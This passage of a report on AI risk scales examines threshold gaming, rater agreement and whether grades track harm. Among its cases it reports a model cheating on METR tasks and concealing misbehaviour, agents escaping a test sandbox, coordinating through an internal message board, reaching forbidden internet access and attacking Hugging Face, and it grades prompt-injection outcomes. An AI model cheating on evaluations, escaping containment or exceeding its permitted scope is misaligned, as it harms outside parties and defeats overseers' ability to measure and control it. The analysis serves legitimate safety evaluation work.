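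The same instruction is cautious when applied to mitigation questions. If the department doesn't know whether a safeguard exists, it gets the least credit by choosing the lowest-scoring option. Not knowing can therefore lower the risk score but not raise the mitigation score.

A weak test has a similar effect to an unknown answer, but leaves a more convincing record. A team that never tries to build a working exploit might call the cascading failure theoretical. That label lowers the threat multiplier, which cuts the agent's contribution to the score from 2.25 to 1.16 and the total to 8.3. The team would have to justify departing from the default multiplier, which OWASP set high because attackers can quickly turn the description of a flaw into a working attack.

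Capability tests leave more room for this. Suppose a model completes any given hacking task on 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. It solves about 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 65% with ten. If the next capability level starts at 50%, the developer can determine the model's level by choosing the number of attempts. Both results are accurate, and the developer can easily defend allowing one attempt per task as a way to save money.

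### Why the incentive gathers near a threshold

A team gains most from a lower score when the reduction removes a duty. Suppose a Canadian department could take six points off any project's score by shading doubtful answers. A project with 90 points would move from Level III to Level II, while one with 120 would drop from 71% to 67% and stay at Level III. The department has a strong reason to shade the answers for the first project and almost none for the second, even though the second is riskier.

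Mitigation credit works the same way. The 15% deduction changes the level only for projects whose risk points are in one of three ranges:

| Risk points | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I |
| 87 to 99 | III | II |
| 129 to 149 | IV | III |

A project with 110 points stays at Level III with or without the deduction, so its department can't lower that level by collecting the mitigation points, honestly or not.

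Bevan and Hood explain that a threshold also gives organisations that do better than the target a reason to let their performance slip until they only just meet it. Similarly, a department with a 70-point project could add data sources and connections worth 14 points before its level rose. Scores would then bunch just below the threshold for two reasons. Some teams would have understated their risks and received the wrong grade, while others would have the right grade but a riskier system, because they had added risk up to the limit.

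Moving the threshold according to past results creates a different problem, the "ratchet effect". Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. AI developers would have the same incentive to hold back if a regulator turned their best past safeguards into next year's minimum. According to Bevan and Hood, attempts to reduce either problem tend to make the other worse.

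### One answer copied across several frameworks

The favourable answers discussed so far each affected one score, but compliance software can copy a single answer into many. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes this in two EU-funded platforms that help small businesses meet cybersecurity rules. Both platforms store links between similar questions in different frameworks. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and its evidence to every linked question. An AI assistant can also suggest new links, which spread later answers further.

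Links can also form chains. In one example, a company answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known software vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan. The software copies the "yes" to a question about managing vulnerabilities in general, from there to one about handling and disclosing them, and from there to one about whether the company's products are free of known exploitable flaws. If the scan covered only one of the company's three product components, the user's one mistake leaves all four answers unsupported.

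Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

claims ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

where F is the number of frameworks and k is the average number of linked questions in each additional one. With four frameworks and k = 3, one answer supports ten claims. They call this an upper bound, since the true number depends on how densely a platform links its questions. They also did not measure how users behave, so the paper shows how a favourable answer could spread but not how often it does.

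The same mechanism would matter for AI scales if organisations reused one answer about, say, human oversight for a security score, a government questionnaire and a customer's supplier review. Someone comparing the three might think they confirmed each other, but more assessments help only if somebody looks at the system again.

Kekatos and colleagues built a graded scale, with six dimensions and an average, to compare the exposure of thirteen products. They gave their own two platforms the lowest average scores. This is another exception to the rule that people grade themselves kindly, but the low scores supported the paper's argument and triggered no duties.

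### Checks that become rituals

Having someone check the scores can go wrong too. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how, beginning in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. According to LSE, where Power teaches, auditing grew from a neutral way to gather and assess evidence into a form of governance and control. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects the worry that a check can reassure everyone involved while revealing little about the work.

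An AI risk review could easily become such a ritual. The reviewer confirms that the team has answered every question, attached a document for every safeguard and obtained the right signatures. The team learns which documents satisfy the reviewer and produces them for the next system. Paz suggests that the organisations with the most capacity for compliance may also be the best at managing appearances. If he is right, the completeness of a file reflects the size of the compliance department more than the risk of the agent.

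Power's later work is less pessimistic. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) presents a model of how auditing sustains itself and expands, and concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine the values of audited organisations and may even strengthen them. If that is right, the effect depends on whether reviewers look beyond the paperwork and whether anyone acts on the problems they find.

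### The reply from defenders of scales

Defenders of scales can accept most of this and still prefer a scale to informal judgment. An official who informally judges a project to be "moderate risk" is under the same pressure as one who fills in a form, but she leaves much less of a record. If a deadline influenced her, nothing on paper shows which fact she played down.

An official who fills in Canada's questionnaire must answer 65 questions about risk, and the final answers are public. The official's department must also review the assessment on a schedule and when the system changes, and be ready to provide documents on request. A critic who sees a score of exactly 62 mitigation points can ask for the evidence behind each one. The benefits department gave contradictory answers about whether its model connects to other systems, and readers can spot this only because the department published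 them.

Pressure on a measure can produce real improvement as well as gaming. An LSE summary of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who says there is "no doubt" that the English targets worked. They made managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". Campbell would distrust waiting-time figures produced under such pressure, and a university's summary of its own research is not a neutral source. But a partly gamed target may still be better than no target. Similarly, a team that installs two real safeguards and exaggerates a third has made its system safer, even if its risk grade is too low.

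A record is useful only if someone outside the team reads it and can get the evidence. A record is also better for catching false answers than shaded ones, because each shaded answer is defensible on its own. Shading is easier to see across many forms, for example when an unusual number of scores fall just below a threshold. The fourth camp therefore needs written scores to make its case, since nobody can look for that pattern in judgements that officials never wrote down.

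## Do different assessors give the same grade?

An assessor can tilt a grade only when two grades are defensible. To find out how often that happens, researchers ask several assessors with no stake in the result to grade the same cases. If their grades often differ by one level, a team that wants a low grade can often choose the lower one without lying.

Some scales are published without a test of whether assessors agree. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of self-directed behaviour, once for when someone is using the system and once for when it is idle. Each step has a pass-or-fail criterion, meant to let independent raters apply the scale consistently. But Presgraves graded all six systems himself, and he had built the one that came first, a conflict he discloses. It averaged 3.71 in use, against 2.43 for the next two. His grades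 may be right, but they don't show whether a second rater would agree.

### Two assessors with the same files

Agreement should be easiest when assessors only have to look at files. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes such a scale for the security of AI software. For each control, such as fixing the exact versions of the other software a project uses, the assessor opens specified files and picks a grade from 0 to 3, with 3 for the strongest control. Fixed rules then turn the grades into a rating of how feasible each known attack technique would be. A computer check found that the rules always give an answer and that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible, but these guarantees don't cover the assessor's choice of grades.

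Two assessors each graded 15 controls in two projects, KServe and vLLM, which are both programs for running AI models. They picked the same grade for 18 of the 30 controls (60%) and were within one step on 29 (96.7%). Chance alone would have produced 32% exact agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.41. The weighted versions are higher:

| Version of kappa | Penalty for one step | Two steps | Three steps | Result |
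|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Quadratic | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.73 |

By common conventions, 0.58 is moderate agreement and 0.73 is substantial, although both describe the same 30 pairs of grades. Which figure is more appropriate depends on how much a one-step difference between grades matters. Huang and colleagues expect such differences to have little effect on the final ratings.

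That may be too optimistic, because 7 of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher grade. Under the framework, an attack technique gets the highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0, however strong the other defences are. A one-step disagreement at the bottom of the scale can therefore change the technique's rating. The assessors agreed on whether a control deserved a 0 for 23 of the 30 controls, which gives a kappa of 0.52.

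Neither assessor was consistently stricter. One gave the higher grade five times and the other seven times, so they seem to have differed more over particular files than over standards. They agreed on 7 controls in KServe and 11 in vLLM. With two people and 30 ratings, it is hard to say how often another pair would agree on another project.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024), a larger study from software security, surveyed 196 users of CVSS, the severity score for software flaws. The users answered some scoring questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of the users scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from the first time. Assessors may therefore disagree partly because each assessor is inconsistent from one occasion to the next.

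OWASP's score for flaws in AI agents starts from a CVSS score, so it inherits this problem, but its formula would partly hide it. In the cascading-failure example, two assessors who differed by one point on CVSS would differ by only about 0.2 on the final score. A study of OWASP's scale could therefore find close agreement even if assessors disagreed about the flaws as much as they do when using CVSS.

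### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Grading how harmful a piece of advice might be takes more judgement than checking a file. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales with a written description for each point. Before grading, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, practising on other answers and discussing where they differed.

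They still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation was 0.269 across all the ratings, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the answers. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood, the two judgements that a risk matrix combines.

The psychiatrists also hardly separated severity from likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that each psychiatrist formed one overall impression and entered it twice. Multiplying the two ratings would then be close to squaring that impression.

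The low correlations partly reflect how similar the answers were. A typical rating was about half a point from the average of the three. If most answers deserve similar grades, small differences between raters can outweigh the differences between answers.

But similarity doesn't explain why some psychiatrists tended to give higher grades than others. Rater A's grades averaged 4.19 and Rater C's averaged 3.64. A graded higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

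The psychiatrists' grades differed most on "boundaries", the scale for whether an answer made the AI's limitations clear. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A's grades ranged from 3 to 5. Of the 170 answers that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2. Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by chance.

Interviews explained the pattern. Rater C gave a high grade only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater B cared most about whether the answer would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat.

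Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such grades produces a standard that none of the experts holds. If A gives an answer a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, a grade neither psychiatrist thinks it deserves. Averaging did raise the intraclass correlation to 0.525, but that figure measures how repeatable the average grade of three such psychiatrists would be and doesn't show which of them is right.

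Assessors disagreed most about answers that might support suicidal thoughts, where a wrong grade could do the most damage. Their ratings of these answers were on average 0.60 points from the three-person mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD, a statistically significant difference.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. They also judged single replies without knowing anything else about the user, which is harder than judging a patient they have met. But an organisation that hires three experts to grade an AI system would often put them in much the same position.

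### Why 88% agreement can mean very little

A high percentage of matching grades can hide poor agreement. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) had the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 57 treatment plans for fictional rheumatology patients. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote 19 of the plans. Gemini graded every plan twice, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero.

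It graded each plan from low to high on three measures. The first, risk level, was how serious the harm would be if the plan were wrong. The other two were whether the plan followed the official guideline and whether the guideline's evidence supported the plan's reasoning.

| What Gemini graded | Same grade both times | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |
| Fit with the guideline | 84% | 0.79 |
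| Fit with the evidence | 81% | 0.74 |

Risk level has the highest percentage agreement and by far the lowest kappa. Gemini rated 52 of the 57 plans as high risk, so two sets of grades would mostly match even if it had assigned the few lower grades at random.

A simpler example shows how this works. Two raters grade 100 systems as low or high risk:

| | Second rater says low | Second rater says high |
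|---|---|---|
| First rater says low | 86 | 6 |
| First rater says high | 6 | 2 |

The raters agree on 88 of the 100 systems. But each rater calls 92 systems low and 8 high, so they would agree on about 85% by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18.

The two raters agree 88% of the time overall, mostly about which systems are low risk. When one rates a system high risk, the other does the same only a quarter of the time. If a high grade triggers an outside review, replacing the first rater with the second would change six of the eight systems reviewed.

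Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa for risk level to the lack of variety in the cases and expects the grade to be more useful where severity varies more. That may be true, but a test in which nearly every plan is high risk can't show whether Gemini can tell high-risk plans from the rest. A better test would include many plans at each level and report agreement on the high-risk ones separately.

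Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version of their rules, in which one weak control cancels out every strong one in the same defence. All 54 attack techniques then got the highest feasibility rating in all five projects they examined. Two assessors using the strict rules would probably agree on every rating, but they couldn't use the ratings to decide which project to fix first.

The same caution applies to a test by IBM researchers in *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026). Three experts checked 50 records from a program that searches for evidence on whether a risk applies to a particular use of AI. They answered "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear" to three questions: whether the risk scenario made sense, whether the evidence was relevant and whether the program had read it correctly. On average, two experts gave the same answer 72% of the time.

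How good that agreement is depends on how often the experts used each answer. If they used all three equally, kappa would be about 0.58. If each expert chose "correct" 80% of the time and split the rest evenly, it would be about 0.18. The experts were checking the program's evidence, so even strong agreement wouldn't show that they would give the same severity grades.

### AI models as raters

Gemini's two sets of grades show how consistent one model is with itself. A panel of different models seems like a stronger test, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports very high agreement among the models on such a panel. The paper's scale grades the worst thing an AI agent did after an attacker planted instructions in material it would read. L0 means no harm, L4 means an effect on another person or on shared data, and L6, the top level, means an escalating chain of harmful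 actions.

Three models from different companies graded 188 recorded episodes, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91. A fixed-rule program also graded each episode, using a log of the agent's actions and the attacker's stated goal. Of the three models, Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the program most often, 97% of the time.

Yet all three models graded every L6 episode as L4. Their grades reflected the worst single action but not the chain of actions. This had little effect on alpha because only three of the 188 episodes were at L6. The sample contained 94 episodes at L0 and 79 at L4, with none at L1 or L2 and one at L5. An alpha of 0.91 is therefore mainly evidence that the models can distinguish harmless episodes from those that affected outsiders, and is very weak evidence about the top of the scale.

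It is also unclear whether the models made the mistake. As an example of L6, Owiredu-Ashley describes an agent that emails data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. But in his table of tools, he rates sending an external email L4 and deleting an email L3, so the severity falls from the first step to the second. A model that gave the example an L4 could have been applying the written scale literally.

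Whether the models or the program was right, agreement between the models could not have exposed the problem, because alpha rises just as much when raters share a mistake as when they agree on the correct grade. Only the comparison with the program revealed the disagreement, and someone has to look at the episodes and the definition of L6 to resolve it.

Shared errors are a greater concern when the judges are copies of the same model. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades published AI agents on eight levels, based on how well their developers built in safety and reliability. The judges score each agent from 0 to 3 on up to 40 features, such as whether it can run without limit and whether it protects passwords. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a level. Panels of three judges, all from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet family, assessed 30 agents from their code and documentation.

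Naik and colleagues then repeated the assessments with new panels. In one comparison, the new panel saw the same material, and in another, covering 22 agents, most of the material had also changed.

| Comparison | Alpha for feature ratings | Same final level | Kappa for levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New panel, same material | 0.89 | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| New panel, mostly different material | 0.81 | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

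In the second comparison, the panels still agreed well on the feature ratings, but hardly better than chance on the final levels. This is possible because alpha leaves out any feature that one of the panels couldn't rate, while the final level still takes it into account. If the judges can't find out whether an agent has a required safety feature, the agent gets no credit for it and may drop a level.

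The judges saw a median of 11 files per project, while the median project had about 134, so the ratings depended heavily on which files were chosen. When Naik and colleagues changed the selection for nine agents to put files with safety-related names first, 23 of 54 safety ratings changed. Only 6 of 54 changed when a new panel saw the same files as before.

Agreement also varied between features. When one judge found a weakness in how an agent isolates the code it runs, another judge found it too 88% of the time. The figure was 25% for whether the agent reports its own failures, the same as for the high-risk grades in the 100-system example. The alpha of 0.85 for the whole panel does not show this difference.

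Naik and colleagues used no human raters. They warn that the judges' errors are correlated and that agreement overstates how independent the judges are. If all three judges think a safety feature is active when it is off by default, adding more copies of the same model won't help. Judges from another company might help, although Owiredu-Ashley's panel had judges from three companies and they still gave identical grades to the disputed episodes.

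### When the scales differ too

These studies mostly asked assessors to use the same scale, but in practice a supplier, its customer and a regulator may each use a different one. Investors have long had this problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance conduct. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared ratings from six agencies and found that the correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

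They divided the disagreement into three sources:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might rate lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Weights accounted for 6%. Two agencies might use the same ratings but count them differently in the total.

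AI scales could differ in the same ways. One scale might include misuse exposure while another leaves it out. Two assessors might both grade autonomy, but one could count how often the agent asks for approval while the other uses a capability test. If the sources of disagreement are similar for AI, two organisations that want comparable scores should agree on how to measure each dimension before settling the weights. This would fit with Dawes's finding that predictions were often insensitive to the exact weights.

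The percentages come from particular agencies' ratings of companies, so they may be quite different for AI systems. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, perhaps because an overall impression influenced the separate grades. The psychiatrists' ratings showed a similar pattern.

A shared legal definition doesn't guarantee the same grade either. In a 2023 study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft EU AI Act. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in lower-risk classes, but could not determine the class of the other 40%. The high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how assessors resolved the unclear cases.

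The exercise shows how much a definition can leave open to interpretation, but it didn't measure agreement between assessors, and it used a draft that later changed.

### What helps assessors agree

Assessors seem to agree more when they can inspect the evidence. In Huang and colleagues' test, disagreements were concentrated where a project described a practice in words but had no file that proved it. The only two-step disagreement was about scanning KServe for vulnerabilities, which one assessor graded 0 and the other 2. A project's documentation may mention such scans without showing whether a failed scan stops a release. The assessors agreed on the grades for fixed software versions in both projects, where they could check a specific file.

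A rule for doubtful cases can also make grades more consistent, even though it gives assessors no new information about the system. When the evidence was ambiguous, Huang and colleagues chose the lower grade for the control, which means a higher risk. Canada's rule for unknown answers does the reverse, but either rule would help assessors agree.

Giving all assessors the same evidence has a similar limitation. It made the AgentStripes levels much more repeatable, but all the judges could still be missing the same file. Naik and colleagues examined 22 cases in which the judges couldn't rate a feature required for a level. In every case, the project contained the material the judges said they needed, but nobody had shown it to them. Naik and colleagues suggest either including the relevant files from the start or letting judges ask for them. Judges who ask for different files might agree less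 often, but their grades would be based on better evidence.

Clear descriptions of each step help when assessors have read the same words differently. For the "boundaries" scale, raters could check whether an answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI and not a professional. Raters A and C could probably agree on that almost every time.

But this question would only make the raters apply Rater C's standard. Rater A would still think an answer could set proper boundaries without the reminder. Asking instead whether the answer recommends professional help would favour Rater A. Whoever writes the description chooses between the two views, and high agreement afterwards would not show that the choice was right.

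More training may not help much with such disputes. Jafari and colleagues accept that longer practice could have made the grades look more consistent, but think the differences of principle would have remained. They recommend methods that preserve expert disagreement instead of averaging it away. Tirupathi and colleagues argue that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because they must also decide which harms to consider.

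When assessors give different grades, an organisation can find out why by asking them to explain their reasoning. If one of them missed a file, showing them the file should resolve the difference. If both read the same file and disagree about what counts as safe enough, someone with the authority to set the standard has to decide.

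## Do the grades track harm?

Even when assessors agree on a grade, it tracks harm only if the scale's dimensions cover the risk, each rating measures the dimension it is meant to measure, and systems with higher grades later cause more harm.

### Where the weights come from

OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus as the provisional multiplier for strong safeguards in its score for flaws in AI agents. It says it limited the reduction because agents behave in ways that even well-tested safeguards can't fully cover. That is a good argument for limiting the reduction, but it would support 0.8 just as well. With 0.8, the cascading failure described earlier would score 7.5 (High) after strong mitigation, instead of 6.3 (Medium).

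The weights on the ten agent factors are harder to defend, because they conflict with OWASP's view of which factors matter. A table in the same document lists the most influential factors for each type of risk. For access control violations, these are tools, identity and memory. But the formula gives every factor a tenth of the weight, whatever the risk. In OWASP's worked example, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and reuses them, and OWASP describes this long memory as the core of the vulnerability. If the agent forgot everything between sessions, the attack would be impossible. Yet changing the memory rating from 1 to 0 lowers the score only from 9.7 to 9.6. An assessor would probably withdraw the finding then, but the formula doesn't require this.

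Presgraves cautions that a high score on his own Autonomous Agency Scale may partly reflect how much a system resembles the ones he had in mind. He developed the scale alongside the systems he first scored, and its seven dimensions closely follow the design of modern agents. He adds that nobody has established that the dimensions deserve equal weight.

His results also depend heavily on one definition. A system gets a 4 for its idle periods only if it does something that no user, schedule or outside event set off. Presgraves's own system, Airi, runs on an internal timer, but he argues that the timer only supplies computing time and that Airi's internal state determines what it does. On that reading, Airi averages 3.86 when idle. He accepts that a rater who rejected the argument would give the affected dimensions at most a 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's 4s, the average would fall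 to 2.14, not far above the next system's 1.86. Presgraves doesn't claim that his scores measure danger, so anyone who used them in a risk assessment would still have to show that self-directed systems do more harm.

No published study seems to have compared the levels that Canada's questionnaire assigns with what later happened to the projects. Officers could easily check the model that sorts unemployment-benefit claims by recalculating a random sample of the claims it marked "no change" and counting how many claimants had lost money. Similar checks of systems at every level could show whether Level III systems harm more people than Level I systems.

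### Three measurements of one model

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR (2026) got three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

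| Treatment of cheating | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest value puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to the Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

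The best way to score cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. Counting it as failure suits a customer who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed. But this means assuming that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and giving a model a lower capability grade the more it cheats. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success partly measures how well the model gets round restrictions, which is a poor measure of its software engineering but could help the assessor judge how dangerous it is.

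Suppose a scale had capability levels starting at 8, 40 and 160 hours, or roughly a working day, week and month. Sol would be at the first level if METR counted cheating as failure, the second if it discarded those attempts and the third if it counted cheating as success. Even with the standard method, the confidence interval runs from below the first level to the start of the second.

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, but METR says the company's review changed none of them. The conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence. A scale that converted task length directly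 into a level would have relied entirely on a value that METR doesn't consider robust.

Mougan and colleagues argue that a useful evaluation must be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. METR's tasks are no longer sensitive enough for the strongest models, since the tasks stop giving reliable results well before 270 hours. Mougan and colleagues also want evaluations to be specific to the risk and to consider how the model's behaviour would lead to harm.

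The usual measure of an agent's resistance to attack, the share of attacks that succeed, can fail to track harm. Owiredu-Ashley rescored such tests by the worst thing the agent did. One defence removed dangerous tools and cut the attack-success rate for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 40% to 0%. But in one episode the agent still reached the attacker through a calendar invitation, which the benchmark missed because it was checking for an email. Another defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, while episodes in the two most severe categories rose from one to three. Those are too few episodes to show that the defence made severe outcomes more likely, but the success rate alone would have suggested a clear improvement.

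A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) suggest this as a possible reason why newer models showed far less risky behaviour in the paper's scenarios.

### CVSS scores and later attacks

Software security is the easiest field in which to study whether higher grades precede more harm, because security firms record which flaws attackers try to use. FIRST, which publishes the CVSS severity score, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

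On its website, FIRST compares the two scores as ways of choosing which flaws to fix. The comparison covers about 139,000 flaws known on 1 October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit about 3,850 of them over the next 30 days.

| Flaws to fix | Number of flaws | Share that attackers tried to exploit | Share of all attacked flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | About 80,000 | 4% | 82% |
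| EPSS estimate of 10% or more | About 3,700 | 65% | 63% |

A high CVSS score carries some information about which flaws will be attacked. Flaws that scored 7 or more were over three times as likely to be attacked as the rest (4% against 1.2%), and they included more of the attacked flaws than the 57% expected from a random selection of the same size. But about 96% of the high-scoring flaws had no recorded attack that month. Selecting flaws by EPSS caught most of the attacked ones with less than a twentieth of the work required when selecting by CVSS.

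In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws to fix at random.

This is partly an unfair test of CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, not how likely attackers are to use it. EPSS also has an advantage because its developers fitted it to records of past attacks. Its success shows that outcome data can improve a scale, but the designers of AI scales mostly lack such data. Even EPSS predicts only attempted attacks, many of which do no damage.

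### The attack on Hugging Face

AI incidents are much rarer than attacks on software flaws, but those of 2026 allow a rough check of whether the grades track harm. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

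The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to find a hidden answer, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), stuck agents began looking for solutions elsewhere. They used a service inside OpenAI's research network to leave notes for each other and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to.

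In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), OpenAI treated the model Sol as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and as below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI said Sol was not Critical in cybersecurity because the model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI gave no level for it in its August account. In its first statement, in July, it had described the model as "even more capable" than Sol. OpenAI also promised that, once it had finished reviewing the incident, it would take its findings to the committee that sets levels under the Preparedness Framework.

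### Level, containment or autonomy?

Sol's part in the attack fits the High level, which covers attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The attack seems to contradict Sol's system card, since OpenAI concluded afterwards that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", but the research model carried out most of it. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had already developed, and others copied some private data. A Sol agent also tried to get wider access to the servers but was denied.

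The research model's actions look closer to Critical, because it exploited previously unknown flaws in more than one organisation's systems without human direction. Deciding whether these systems count as "many" well-defended critical systems requires the same judgement that OpenAI later had to make about Astra.

Both levels also describe one model at a time, while the attackers were a group of agents that shared what they found. OpenAI says this let them achieve much more than any single agent might have. Tests of isolated agents could therefore have graded each model accurately and still underestimated the danger.

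The clearest failure was in containing the agents. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure everything they could do. It had programs that monitor models' written reasoning but didn't use them in these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

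People had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

A Critical grade might still have helped, although OpenAI had not yet defined the safeguards for that level. After the attack, OpenAI began requiring reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations.

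OpenAI's framework doesn't grade autonomy, so there was no autonomy grade that could have been too low. OpenAI had reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users hadn't asked for, although the rates were low. METR had also seen Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour. Both findings were relevant to the attack, which began as an attempt to cheat on a test, but neither changed a grade.

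An autonomy grade based on what OpenAI allowed the agents to do might not have helped either. OWASP's scale is for flaws in deployed agents, but four of its ten factors show the problem:

| Factor | As OpenAI intended | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5: acts alone only in a sandbox | 1: acts alone on live systems |
| Tools | 0.5: narrow, approved access | 1: administrator access |
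| Identity | 0: one fixed account | 1: uses other people's credentials |
| Other agents | 0: works in isolation | 1: works in a large group |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

An assessor who had read the design documents could have honestly chosen the first column. Those ratings depended on the sandbox holding, so they didn't show what would happen if it failed. For an agent with these capabilities, it would be safer to record a second set of ratings that assumed an escape.

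The attack also made the test results less meaningful. Most of the agents had obtained the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's grading program didn't check how they got it, so it would have counted cheating as success. Counting cheating as success also pushed METR's estimate for Sol beyond 270 hours.

### Why a few incidents can't validate a scale

The attack is weak evidence for OpenAI's levels, even though a model that it treated as High was involved, because even an accurate scale can look useless in a small sample. If 10% of models at High and 2% of models below High caused a serious incident each year, a group of ten High models would have more incidents than a group of ten lower models only 58% of the time. The groups would tie 35% of the time, usually at zero, and the lower group would have more incidents the other 7% of the time. A study would need about 140 models in each group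 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Incidents are also not independent. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, but they shared a message board and a faulty sandbox, so it is closer to one observation than two. Models with high cybersecurity grades probably also take more hacking tests with their safeguards off, which gives them more opportunities to attack something.

On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of one of its hacking tests. OpenAI reports that Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events and another lab's models for the other 17. These counts don't show that Sol is safer, because they don't account for how many runs each had. If the other lab's models had ten times as many runs, Sol would have the higher rate.

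### When a high grade prevents the harm

More data wouldn't fully settle whether the grades track harm, because a high grade can trigger safeguards that prevent the harm it predicted. Similarly, a patient's high risk score for a heart attack can look wrong because the patient took medicine in response and never had one.

Suppose an organisation grades 200 agents as low risk and 200 as high risk. Without safeguards, 2% of the low-graded agents and 20% of the high-graded ones would cause an incident in a year. The organisation then adds safeguards that prevent 95% of the high-graded agents' incidents.

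| | Incidents among 200 low-graded agents | Incidents among 200 high-graded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grades, no safeguards | 4 | 40 |
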